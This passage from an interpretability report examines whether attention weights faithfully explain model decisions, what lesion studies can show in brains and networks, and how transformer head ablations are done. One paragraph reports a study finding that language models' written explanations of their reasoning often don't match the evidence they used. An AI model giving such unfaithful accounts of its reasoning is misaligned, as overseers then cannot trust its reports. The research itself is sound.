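| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
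| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

The adversarial models predicted about as well as the originals, with clearly different attention. Making the attention diverge further lowered scores on some tasks. The diabetes score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, while the film review score was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate. However, they confirmed that alternative attention patterns exist and warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

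Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave adversarial attention to the simple word-by-word network. It scored 0.592 on SST, compared with 0.812 with equal weights, and 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.863. On the anaemia task, adversarial attention worked as well as the original, which they attributed to a few telltale words that received attention even in the adversarial model. When they set *λ* to zero, so that the second model only had to match predictions, its attention stayed close to the original, with divergences between 0.04 and 0.10. So the attention patterns aren't arbitrary, and they move as far as the adversarial ones did only when the model is trained to make them differ.

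After this exchange, the substitutions made separately for each text are weak evidence, but the trained adversaries support a similar conclusion by a sounder method. The correlation results still hold, though gradients are not a gold standard. So do Serrano and Smith's results. They edited weights by hand, so their models received patterns that the attention layer would never have produced, but they edited every ranking in the same way and didn't search for a combination that would count against attention.

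The adversaries also matter for comparisons between models. A term in the training objective caused their attention to differ, so the training claim is true of them, but their predictions barely changed.

### How much of the problem comes from the encoder

A bidirectional recurrent network can put information from anywhere in the text into any word's vector. A high attention weight on "waste" in a review may therefore reflect information from much of the review, not just that word. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing reduced the agreement between attention and gradients. Their results support this, since agreement was much higher with an encoder that processes each word separately. That encoder was about as accurate as the recurrent one on classification, but much less accurate on question answering.

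Serrano and Smith tested the idea more directly by training models with mixing across the whole text, mixing across near neighbours only, and no mixing. Decisions flipped sooner when vectors drew only on neighbouring words, and much sooner when each vector contained a single word. With no mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. But for models with one attention layer, accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points lower than with a recurrent encoder.

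Mixing can also make the weights irrelevant. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who found that recurrent encoders tend to give all the words similar vectors. If the vectors were identical, every set of weights would produce the same sum, so shuffling the weights would have no effect.

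The exact numbers from the 2019 results don't carry over to transformers, because a transformer has many heads in many layers, and Serrano and Smith warned that such designs could behave differently. The same reason for suspicion still applies, since transformers mix information between positions at every layer, but the 2019 results don't settle the matter for them.

### When a highly attended part counts against the output

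The 2019 tests mostly measured how much a part of the input matters, and rarely whether it supports or opposes the output. Liu and colleagues point out that a part can matter a great deal and still count against the output. In their example, a restaurant review praises the "good service" but calls something "horrible garbage", and the model classifies the review as negative. Attention weights are never negative, so they can only show how important each phrase is, and a reader may mistake the praise for a reason behind the prediction.

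They turned this into a test of polarity, meaning whether a part supports or suppresses the output. The test takes the part *x*\* with the largest explanation score, ignoring its sign, removes or masks it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer *ŷ*:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If the explanation gave *x*\* a positive score, removing it should lower confidence, making Δ*C* positive. Liu and colleagues count a violation if confidence rises instead. For example, if removing the most attended region of an image raises an answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.78, Δ*C* is −0.08, which means the region had been lowering the answer's probability.

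They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, using recurrent, convolutional and transformer models, and averaged the results over three ways of removing part of the input. Raw attention failed on 31% of restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Weighting by the length of the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed, didn't solve the problem, because a length can't be negative either.

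Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention to its lack of a sign, but their own breakdown suggests a second cause. When they multiplied the weights by the size of the gradient, without its sign, violations still fell to 15%, 7% and 25%. Those scores can't mark a part as negative either, so the improvement must have come from choosing a different top part. Raw attention therefore often picks the wrong part, in addition to failing to show the direction of its effect.

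The violation rates need careful interpretation because the test records only whether confidence rises or falls. If the top-weighted part has almost no effect, removing it may shift confidence slightly in either direction, more or less by chance. Some violations may therefore involve parts that are irrelevant to the answer rather than strong evidence against it. A high weight on irrelevant material would still be a bad explanation, but that is a different fault from a high weight on evidence against the answer.

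Four standard measures of faithfulness didn't reveal these violations. Liu and colleagues grouped explanations by how often they violated polarity, and every group scored almost the same on each measure. For nearly every method, violations also became more common as the researchers added layers to simple networks, so a method that performs well in a shallow model may do worse in a deep one.

### A study of human trust

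In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether heat maps help people. They chose image classification, where earlier work had found that the maps agree well with importance, so that a bad result couldn't be blamed on unfaithful maps. They divided 180 people with no background in computer vision into nine groups. All nine saw images with a network's predictions. One group saw nothing else, five also saw heat maps, and three also saw other kinds of explanation, such as the concepts that influenced a prediction or the changes to an image that would have altered it.

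Afterwards the participants predicted which images the network would classify correctly. The groups with heat maps did no better than the group without explanations, while the groups that saw concepts or altered images did significantly better. On a scale from 0 to 9, the heat maps scored between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

Despite its title, the study used what this report calls saliency maps, not attention weights. It produced these "attention maps" with gradients, relevance propagation and LIME from VGG-16, an image classifier without attention heads. The results are a reason to doubt that highlighting image regions helps people predict a network's mistakes. That doubt would extend to maps of attention weights if they had the same effect on people. The results have no bearing on whether attention weights are faithful.

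### Learning which heads to trust in language models

Large language models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and averaging over them is a crude way to use their weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treated each head's weights as a clue of unknown value and learned from experiments how much to rely on it. Their method, AT2, scores a part *s* of the input by

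$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where *a<sub>ℓh</sub>*(*s*) is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to that part while the model writes its answer, and *θ<sub>ℓh</sub>* is the learned coefficient for that head.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random sets of sentences or words from many training inputs and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. They then choose the coefficients that best predict these changes. For a new answer, AT2 combines attention weights that the model has already computed, so it needs no further deletions.

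Suppose one head has a coefficient of 2 and another has 0. The first head gives one sentence a weight of 0.1 and a second sentence 0.3, while the other head gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The plain average is higher for the first sentence (0.35 against 0.20), but the learned score is higher for the second (0.6 against 0.2). The learned score ignores the head that gave the first sentence its high weight, because that head's weights did not help predict the effect of deletions.

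In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the language model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a footballer's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances in the match report, while two other heads they show emphasised seemingly unrelated text. They report that AT2 predicts the effects of deletions about as well as methods that test many deletions for every answer, even where a plain average of attention weights across heads is quite inaccurate. Using AT2 to remove unimportant context also improved the models' answers.

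This answers part of the 2019 criticism. Attention weights contain usable information about what influenced an output, but the weights alone don't show which heads carry it. That evidence has to come from interventions. The coefficients are also specific to one model. If further training changes what a head does, the old coefficients may no longer fit, so anyone comparing AT2 scores before and after fine-tuning would have to check the scores against new deletions in both models.

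*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. It averages each head's attention from a stretch of generated text to a region of the image. With 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives 1,152 numbers per region, which are used to predict what would happen if that region were blocked. The training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct. This leaves open whether the estimates hold up when the model is wrong, which is when people most want an explanation.

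*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were instructed to avoid. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The average weights therefore didn't distinguish failures from successes, but because they were averaged over heads, one or two decisive heads could have differed without changing the average much.

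### Combining weights without learned coefficients

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, used only the attention weights to look for tokens that receive strong attention throughout the network. In each layer, their method takes the highest weight that any head gives to a token, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. It then multiplies the results for all layers together. In a three-layer network, a token whose highest weight is 0.5 in every layer scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. A token whose highest weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0 scores about 0.17, although the average of its weights is higher.

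Lan and colleagues tested their method on 350 reading-comprehension questions with Llama 3.1-8B. The main measure was how well a method ranks the words of the correct answer within the passage. Their method scored 0.601, against 0.565 for AttnLRP, a relevance-propagation method, 0.147 for attention rollout and 0.113 for random scores. But a method can rank those words highly without showing how the model found the answer, so this is closer to a test of plausibility. The test is also generous, because it uses each method's best score over all the steps of generating the answer.

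Lan and colleagues' method scored −0.118 on a test of faithfulness that removes tokens in order of importance and tracks how improbable the text is under the model. AttnLRP scored −0.126 and rollout −0.039, where lower is better. The uncertainty on these figures is about 0.01, so Lan and colleagues' method and AttnLRP are roughly level, and rollout is far behind. They report that their method needs 22% less memory and 30% less time. A weakness of the formula is that an attention sink, which receives heavy weight in almost every layer, will tend to score highly for consistency even if it contributes almost nothing.

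In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) changed the inputs to language models and found that the models' written explanations of their reasons often don't match the evidence the models relied on. They then steered each model's attention, while it wrote its explanation, towards the tokens that had mattered, and the explanations became more faithful across several models. They identified those tokens using heat maps from a separate attribution method that they considered faithful. The result shows that attention is a useful place to intervene, but it leaves open whether the model's own attention weights would have identified the right tokens.

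### A fault in the measurements

Comparisons like these depend on how faithfulness is measured. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in a popular pair of measures. Both treat a word's importance score as a probability. The sufficiency measure keeps each word with that probability and checks how well the model's output is preserved. The comprehensiveness measure removes each word with that probability and checks how much the output changes.

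A method that gives words higher scores overall has an unfair advantage, because it keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test. On film reviews with Llama 3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention from the last layer kept 17. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132 and attention got 0.052. Random scores came second of the eight methods compared because they left more of the review in place.

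Huang and Chan address this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.4. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, last-layer attention beat random scores on sufficiency for both language models tested, by 0.493 to 0.427 for the first and 0.461 to 0.365 for the second. On comprehensiveness it was about level with random scores, at 0.768 against 0.779 for the first model and 0.507 against 0.499 for the second. The first model's comprehensiveness averages are a little misleading because one dataset with unusually large values dominates them. Attention beat random scores on three of the five datasets for that model and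 four of the five for the other, so it carries some information, though not reliably.

Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, scored best on comprehensiveness. No method dominated on sufficiency. Huang and Chan designed both Grad-ELLM and the new measure, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The flaw doesn't affect every earlier result. Serrano and Smith measured how many vectors had to be removed before a decision changed, so the number removed was itself the result. Tests that remove tokens strictly in order of rank, like the one Lan and colleagues used, are also unaffected because they remove the same number for each method. But even with the corrected measures, the methods in Huang and Chan's study beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether the models need that much context to do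 the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

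## What lesion studies can show, in brains and in networks

The tests described so far changed a model's inputs or its attention weights. An experimenter can also damage the model itself, by switching off a head, a layer or a single unit, and see what it can no longer do. Neurologists have reasoned this way about injured brains since the 19th century, and much of what they have learned about how the reasoning goes wrong also applies to artificial networks.

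### From damage to function

A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task needs it. Similarly, an attention head can put a high weight on a word that doesn't affect the output. According to *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition*, the strongest evidence that a behaviour needs a region is a specific deficit when the region stops working.

The best-known case is patient HM. Surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, including most of the hippocampus, and afterwards he couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for forming new memories.

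HM's case shows only that he needed the missing tissue to do well on those tests. It doesn't show what the tissue computed, or that it was enough on its own. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* adds that studies of patients are only quasi-experimental, because the patients may have differed from other people before the injury, for example because of small, unnoticed strokes.

### Single and double dissociation

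HM's pattern is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. Patient A has the same pattern in this table of invented scores (out of 100).

| | Repeating digits | Learning word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy average | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 93 | 40 |
| Patient B | 45 | 92 |
| Patient C | 90 | 65 |
| Patient D | 20 | 40 |

Patient A's scores might mean that the two tasks depend on different systems, or only that learning pairs is harder. Chater and Ganis (1991) compare this to running and walking. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, yet running uses the same parts of the body and just demands more of them. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice calls a dissociation of this kind a resource artefact.

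Patient B has the opposite pattern, and in 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named such a combination a double dissociation. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a real counterpart to patient B. After a severe head injury, patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new material normally. When Shallice first heard about KF from a colleague, he told her the case was theoretically impossible, because in the accepted model every long-term memory passed through short-term memory first. KF's case helped displace that model.

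Difficulty alone can't explain the scores of both A and B. Suppose scores on both tasks depend on a single resource, and more of it never lowers either score. A repeats digits better than B, so A must have more of the resource. But B learns pairs better than A, so B must have more, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the general proof.

Patient C is better at digits than at pairs, and patient D is better at pairs than at digits, but C scores higher than D on both tasks. These scores are not enough to show another double dissociation, because one system with two degrees of damage could produce them if digit repetition survives moderate damage and then collapses, while pair learning declines steadily. Davies explains that this is why Shallice compared patients with each other on each task instead of only comparing each patient's own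 two scores.

### Why a double dissociation doesn't prove separate modules

The proof fails if more of the resource can raise one score and lower the other. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). They proposed looking for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, which combines one comparison where the two scores move in opposite directions with another where they move together.

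The four patients in the table form a reversed association. From A to B, one score falls and the other rises, while from C to D both fall. No single process can produce this pattern if its effect on each task always runs in one direction, whether up or down. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) showed in *Beyond Existence* that the pattern does not rule out that both tasks use the same two processes, or that one process depends entirely on the other.

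Two processes also need not be separate modules. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The same system digests both foods, apart from some small chemical differences, but someone who knew no anatomy might conclude from these two cases that each food has its own digestive system.

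Chater's other example involves backup strategies. A person with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left hand. A person with injured legs can write while sitting down but can't pick fruit. The tasks dissociate in both directions, although a healthy person uses the legs and the right hand for both.

Shallice gives an example of a double dissociation in a system without separate components. One patient has a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another has one at 15 degrees, so each can see where the other can't. The damage is to different places in one continuous map. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a study that systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and concludes that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules of a modular system.

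Davies replies that few neuropsychologists treated double dissociation as a logical proof. They use it to choose the best available explanation, as other scientists use their data. KF's case, for example, counted against a particular model that couldn't produce his scores. Chater agrees that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence when a class of models can't reproduce it. A dissociation is thus more useful for rejecting a stated model than for discovering the right one.

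### Distant effects, recovery and blood vessels

Neurologists also have to be sure that the damaged region caused the deficit. Damage to one region can disrupt a healthy region that depended on its signals, an effect known as diaschisis, so a deficit may come from tissue that looks intact on a scan. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus, and recommends mapping deficits onto networks of connected regions as well as single regions.

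The absence of a deficit is just as hard to interpret. By the time of the test, the patient may have relearned the task or found another way to do it, or a second structure may have been able to perform it all along. Neuropsychologists usually assume that damage can remove components of the mind but can't add new ones. Davies points out that compensation needn't violate this assumption, because a patient can use the surviving components in a new way.

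Strokes cause a further problem because the tissue supplied by a blocked artery tends to die together, whatever that tissue does. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how far this misleads the standard analysis, which tests each small cube of brain separately for a link with a deficit. They took scans of real lesions from 581 stroke patients and invented 90,469 functions, each dependent on a single cube two millimetres wide. A patient "lost" a function if the lesion included its cube.

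Because Mah and colleagues had chosen the true location themselves, they could measure the error directly. The centre of the region found by the analysis was on average 15.7 mm from the true cube, far enough to assign a function to the wrong lobe. The errors followed the branches of the arteries. In these simple simulations the region always included the true cube, so the error was in the region's centre, which researchers often report.

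The error was larger in a more realistic simulation, where Mah and colleagues made a deficit depend on damage to either of two areas that researchers have linked to spatial neglect, a failure to notice one side of space. The analysis placed the centre in a third area, the superior temporal gyrus, where an earlier lesion study had located neglect. That study could therefore have produced the same result even if the gyrus played no part. Adding patients doesn't correct the error, because every new sample contains the same bias. A statistical method that considered the whole pattern of damage at once recovered the two areas, and *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* later reduced the error by modelling the territories of the blood vessels.

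### Sham operations and reversible inactivation

Experiments on animals allow better controls. An animal may perform worse after surgery because of the anaesthetic, the opening in the skull or the path of the instrument. In a sham control, other animals undergo the same operation without the intended damage, and the difference between the groups gives the effect of the lost tissue. This deals with part of the placebo problem described earlier, in which an intervention has an effect through something other than the supposed cause.

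Researchers can also inactivate a region temporarily, for example by cooling it, and test the same animal before, during and after. This gives the brain little time to reorganise. If performance drops during inactivation and recovers afterwards, lasting damage from the procedure is unlikely to explain the drop. In people, the main options are magnetic and electrical stimulation, which Mah and colleagues describe as limited to accessible parts of the cortex and to short periods. Neither method prevents diaschisis. A cooled region stops sending signals to connected regions just as a destroyed one does, and those regions have had no time to adapt.

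### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody knows the true function of each brain region, so it is hard to tell whether a lesion study got the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and games consoles, and treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its "behaviours".

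Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They then started each game and counted a loss of function if the system failed to draw the first frame. Damage to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damage to 200 stopped two, and damage to 186 stopped just one. Another 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

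Transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and no transistor is specialised for a game, though the usual reasoning would call some of the 186 Donkey Kong transistors. One game's program may need an operation before its first frame that the other two don't. A different set of games would give a different list, and the same games might too if the test went past the first frame. For the same reason, the 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect are not necessarily idle.

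The type of damage also affects what a lesion can show. A transistor that is stuck on keeps sending a signal, so a game may fail because other circuits receive a wrong signal rather than because a function is missing. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could control exactly what the chip computes, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation.

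They also recorded the chip without damaging it. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of the five they show is directly involved in setting it. Readers of attention weights can make the same mistake of inferring what a part does from what its activity tracks. Even a lesion wouldn't fully correct this mistake. If removing a head stops a driving agent from braking for cyclists but not for cars, the head may compute something general, such as relative speed, that the agent needs when approaching a cyclist but not a car.

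### Which problems disappear in artificial networks

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a deep learning model with perfect precision, which they can't do in a brain. An experimenter can remove exactly one head and then restore the original network, so differences that existed before the injury can't confound the comparison. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a reply by one of Mah's co-authors, stressed that the group's main problem was the structure of the lesions, not the complexity of the brain. In a network, the experimenter chooses the lesions, so that problem disappears.

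Removing a part from a network requires putting something in its place, such as zeros or an average value, and this choice can affect the result. Removing random parts of the same size is a useful counterpart to a sham operation. If that harms performance just as much, the effect isn't specific to the part under study.

Diaschisis has a close counterpart in artificial networks, since every layer after the lesion receives altered input. Redundancy is also present in these networks. Meyes, Lu and colleagues examined a small and a large image classifier in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). The small one had 20 units in its first hidden layer and recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They removed units from that layer by setting the units' incoming connections to zero.

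Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. A third unit mattered mainly for the digit 1, but calling it a "1" detector would be premature, as the microprocessor example shows. Removing a fourth lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points. That improvement is hard to explain if each part simply contributes its own function.

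Meyes and colleagues then removed units in pairs. When one pair was removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had classified correctly after the loss of either unit alone. Each unit could compensate for the loss of the other, so removing them one at a time had not revealed their importance for this digit.

Unlike a brain, a network can't relearn a task between the damage and the test, because its parameters stay fixed after an ablation unless someone resumes training. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in an important layer of VGG-19, a large classifier, and then retrained it. After a single pass through the training data, it came within one percentage point of its original accuracy. Even without retraining, later layers of a language model can partly make up for a missing attention head within the same run.

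Neuropsychologists also assume that healthy people share the same mental architecture, which lets them combine evidence from different patients. Researchers can test the equivalent assumption about networks directly by training several from different seeds. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) trained five networks to guide a metal loop along a wire. They divided one layer of each network into ten groups of neurons and removed one group at a time. No removal abolished an action. When they sorted the 50 groups into six clusters by the effect of removing them, every cluster included groups from at least four of the five networks. They took this as evidence that similar parts had emerged each time.

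Most of this overlap could be chance. If ten groups fell at random into six equally likely clusters, a network would have no group in a given cluster only 16% of the time. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more small classifiers and found that classifying some digits tended to depend on a few units more than classifying others did. The pattern was largely specific to each network, so a lesion result from one seed may not hold for another.

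### What an ablation says about a causal model

Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a special case of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a complicated one. Roughly, the simple model is accurate if an intervention on it has the same result as the matching intervention on the network. In the simple model for an ablation, the output depends on two variables, the input and a switch that records whether a part is intact.

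A single ablation tests little. If the output changes, it depends on whether the ablated part is intact, but this doesn't show what the part does when it is intact. To test whether a head carries the distance to the car ahead, an experimenter needs a causal model with a variable for that distance. The experimenter then has to change the head's output to match different distances and check that the braking changes accordingly.

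### Removing several parts at once

Two imaginary networks, each with two units, show why single lesions fail. In the first, either unit can do the task alone, while in the second, the task needs both.

| Working units | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 100 | 0 |
| Second only | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first network, removing either unit alone changes nothing, so single lesions suggest that neither matters. In the second, removing either unit alone lowers performance by all 100 available points, so the two losses add up to 200.

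Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed in 2004 to analyse lesions with Shapley values, the method of dividing a result fairly among contributors that came up earlier in connection with attention flow. The value of unit *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* units, *S* is a set of working units that doesn't include *i*, and *v* is the score with only those units working. This amounts to starting with every unit off, switching them on one by one in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when unit *i* comes on. In the first network, the first unit adds 100 if it comes on first and 0 if it comes on second, so its value is 50, and so is the other unit's.

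The second network also gives 50 and 50. Shapley values divide the credit correctly in both cases but don't show whether the units are substitutes or partners. To find out, the experimenter can take the score with both units, subtract the score with each one alone, and add the score with neither. The result is −100 for the substitutes and +100 for the partners.

The amount of computation grows quickly, because *n* units have 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations. Twenty units have about a million, and the 48 heads of the original transformer's encoder have about 281 trillion, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of orders for all but small networks. Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag tested every combination in a small network that plays an arcade game, and found that single lesions gave a biased picture of what its parts contributed. Malherbe, Cheng and colleagues (2021),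 in *Game-theoretical mapping of fundamental brain functions*, applied a game-theoretical method to stroke patients and reported synergies between brain regions. A drawback in artificial networks is that many combinations leave most of the parts switched off, and the network never normally operates in that state.

### Present function and past training

Even a well-designed lesion study tests only what a part does now. If an injury leaves a literate adult unable to read, that is evidence that reading needs the damaged region, but not that learning to read changed that region. To show that, researchers would have to study people before and after they learn to read, or compare readers with people who never learned.

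Likewise, the penalised driving agent may stop braking when engineers remove a head, but the plain agent may depend on the same head just as much.

Meyes and colleagues found that removing the units whose incoming connections had changed most from their random starting values tended to do the most harm, both in the first small network and on average across the 20 others. This seems to link a unit's importance to training as a whole, but it can't link it to one term in a reward, because the penalised and plain agents both started from random parameters and training changed both extensively.

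Engineers could remove the same head from both agents and compare the losses. A larger loss in the penalised agent would suggest that it relies on the head more. But training alters many parts of a network together, as a blocked artery damages many brain areas together, so the head with the visible change may have changed alongside the part that lengthened the gap. If the penalty reliably changes both, training more agents won't separate their effects, just as adding stroke patients doesn't remove the bias from a lesion study.

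## Removing heads and attention links in transformers

An experimenter can remove one attention head from a transformer, or cut the link between two positions, without changing any other part of the model. The result depends on which values the experimenter substitutes, and on whether they replace the head's output or only its attention pattern. Published ablations differ on both points, so two studies of the same head can have conflicting results even if neither contains a mistake.

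### Editing the output or the pattern

To ablate a head's output, the experimenter runs the model on an input, lets the head compute its output vector, and adds a different vector to the running sum in its place. The later layers then use the altered sum, and the experimenter compares the new prediction with the original.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, chosen at random. Any one input may be unusual, so it is best to repeat resample ablation with several.

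Other edits change the attention weights and leave the values alone. In attention knockout, the experimenter sets the weight of a chosen link to zero and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. If the link to position *k* had weight *α<sub>k</sub>*, the weight on every other position *j* becomes

$$\alpha'_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_k}$$

An experimenter can remove an attention link by setting its score to minus infinity before softmax. This gives the same weights as setting the link's weight to zero after softmax and rescaling the others to sum to 1. To force a uniform pattern, the experimenter gives each of the *n* available positions a weight of 1/*n*.

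The head from the first worked example had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the values 10, 20 and 30. Suppose its average output over a dataset is 18, and its output on a randomly chosen input is 23.

| Edit | Head's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | How does the model do if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | 18 | Does it matter that the head's output varies with the input? |
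| Resample ablation | 23 | Does it matter that the output comes from this input? |
| Knockout of the first link | 22.7 | Does it matter that the head draws on the first position? |
| Uniform pattern | 20 | Does it matter which positions the head favours? |

Without rescaling, the knockout would give 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or 7.5, which is lower than all three values, so no set of attention weights could produce it. But rescaling also raises the second position's weight from 0.24 to 0.73, and the prediction may change because of that extra weight rather than the missing link. Cutting another link of similar weight is a useful comparison.

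Replacing a head's output tests the whole head, including what it takes from each position. Testing the attention weights themselves requires changing the attention pattern. If a head passes on nearly the same vector from every position, removing its output could ruin the prediction, even though changing its pattern would have little effect. Similarly, if engineers remove a head from the penalised driving agent and the gap to the car ahead shrinks, they have shown that the head matters, but not that its heavier weights on cars do.

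Knockout suits questions about one part of the input, such as the empty reasoning block discussed in the section on language models before and after training. Replacing a head's attention weights with a uniform pattern tests whether the network being studied relies on which positions the head attends to. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights models couldn't be used to test this because they were trained separately.

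An experimenter can also test a hypothesis about a head by forcing it to use a specific attention pattern. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, cite work by Singh and colleagues that made heads copy from the previous token. If the model does as well as before, the forced pattern adequately describes the head's attention on those inputs.

### Why zeroing can mislead

Suppose a head outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. In training, later layers received only these two values from it, so removing the head by setting its output to zero gives them a value far from any they were trained on, which is the placebo problem again.

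If the model passes the head's number on unchanged, and the experimenter measures damage as the average squared change in the output, zero ablation gives (16 + 36) / 2 = 26. Resample ablation gives 2, because half the draws match and the other half miss by 2. Mean ablation gives 1. All three edits remove the same information, whether the input was a 4 or a 6, but the head's apparent importance ranges from 1 to 26.

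Replacing a head's output with its mean or with a resampled output can mislead too. If a head outputs either 0 or 10, its mean of 5 is also a value that later layers never normally receive. A resampled output is one the head does produce, but it may contradict the rest of the network, for example by indicating a car that no other head has detected.

Li and Janson call the loss of information about the input *deletion* and the insertion of misleading information *spoofing*. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or put the model into a state that no training input produced. To find out how important a head is, an experimenter wants to measure deletion alone.

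Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one way ablation disturbs a model. Before a transformer turns its running sum into a prediction, it divides the sum by a factor proportional to the sum's length. Removing a head usually shortens the sum, so the transformer divides by a smaller factor, which amplifies what the other parts added.

The researchers examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the right answer. The factor shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. The researchers recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the factor at its original value.

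### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(X;a),\,M(X)\bigr)$$

Here *M*(*X*) is the model's normal prediction for input *X*, *M*(*X*; *a*) is its prediction with the component fixed at the constant *a*, and the loss measures how much the two differ on average over a dataset *D*. No formula gives the constant directly, so the method starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if results on held-out examples stop improving.

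The best constant does no more damage on average than any other replacement that ignores the input. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the least harmful constant in the mixture. The best constant already carries no information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

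They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives the apple to someone. The correct next word is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They took this to mean that about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was caused by the zeros themselves.

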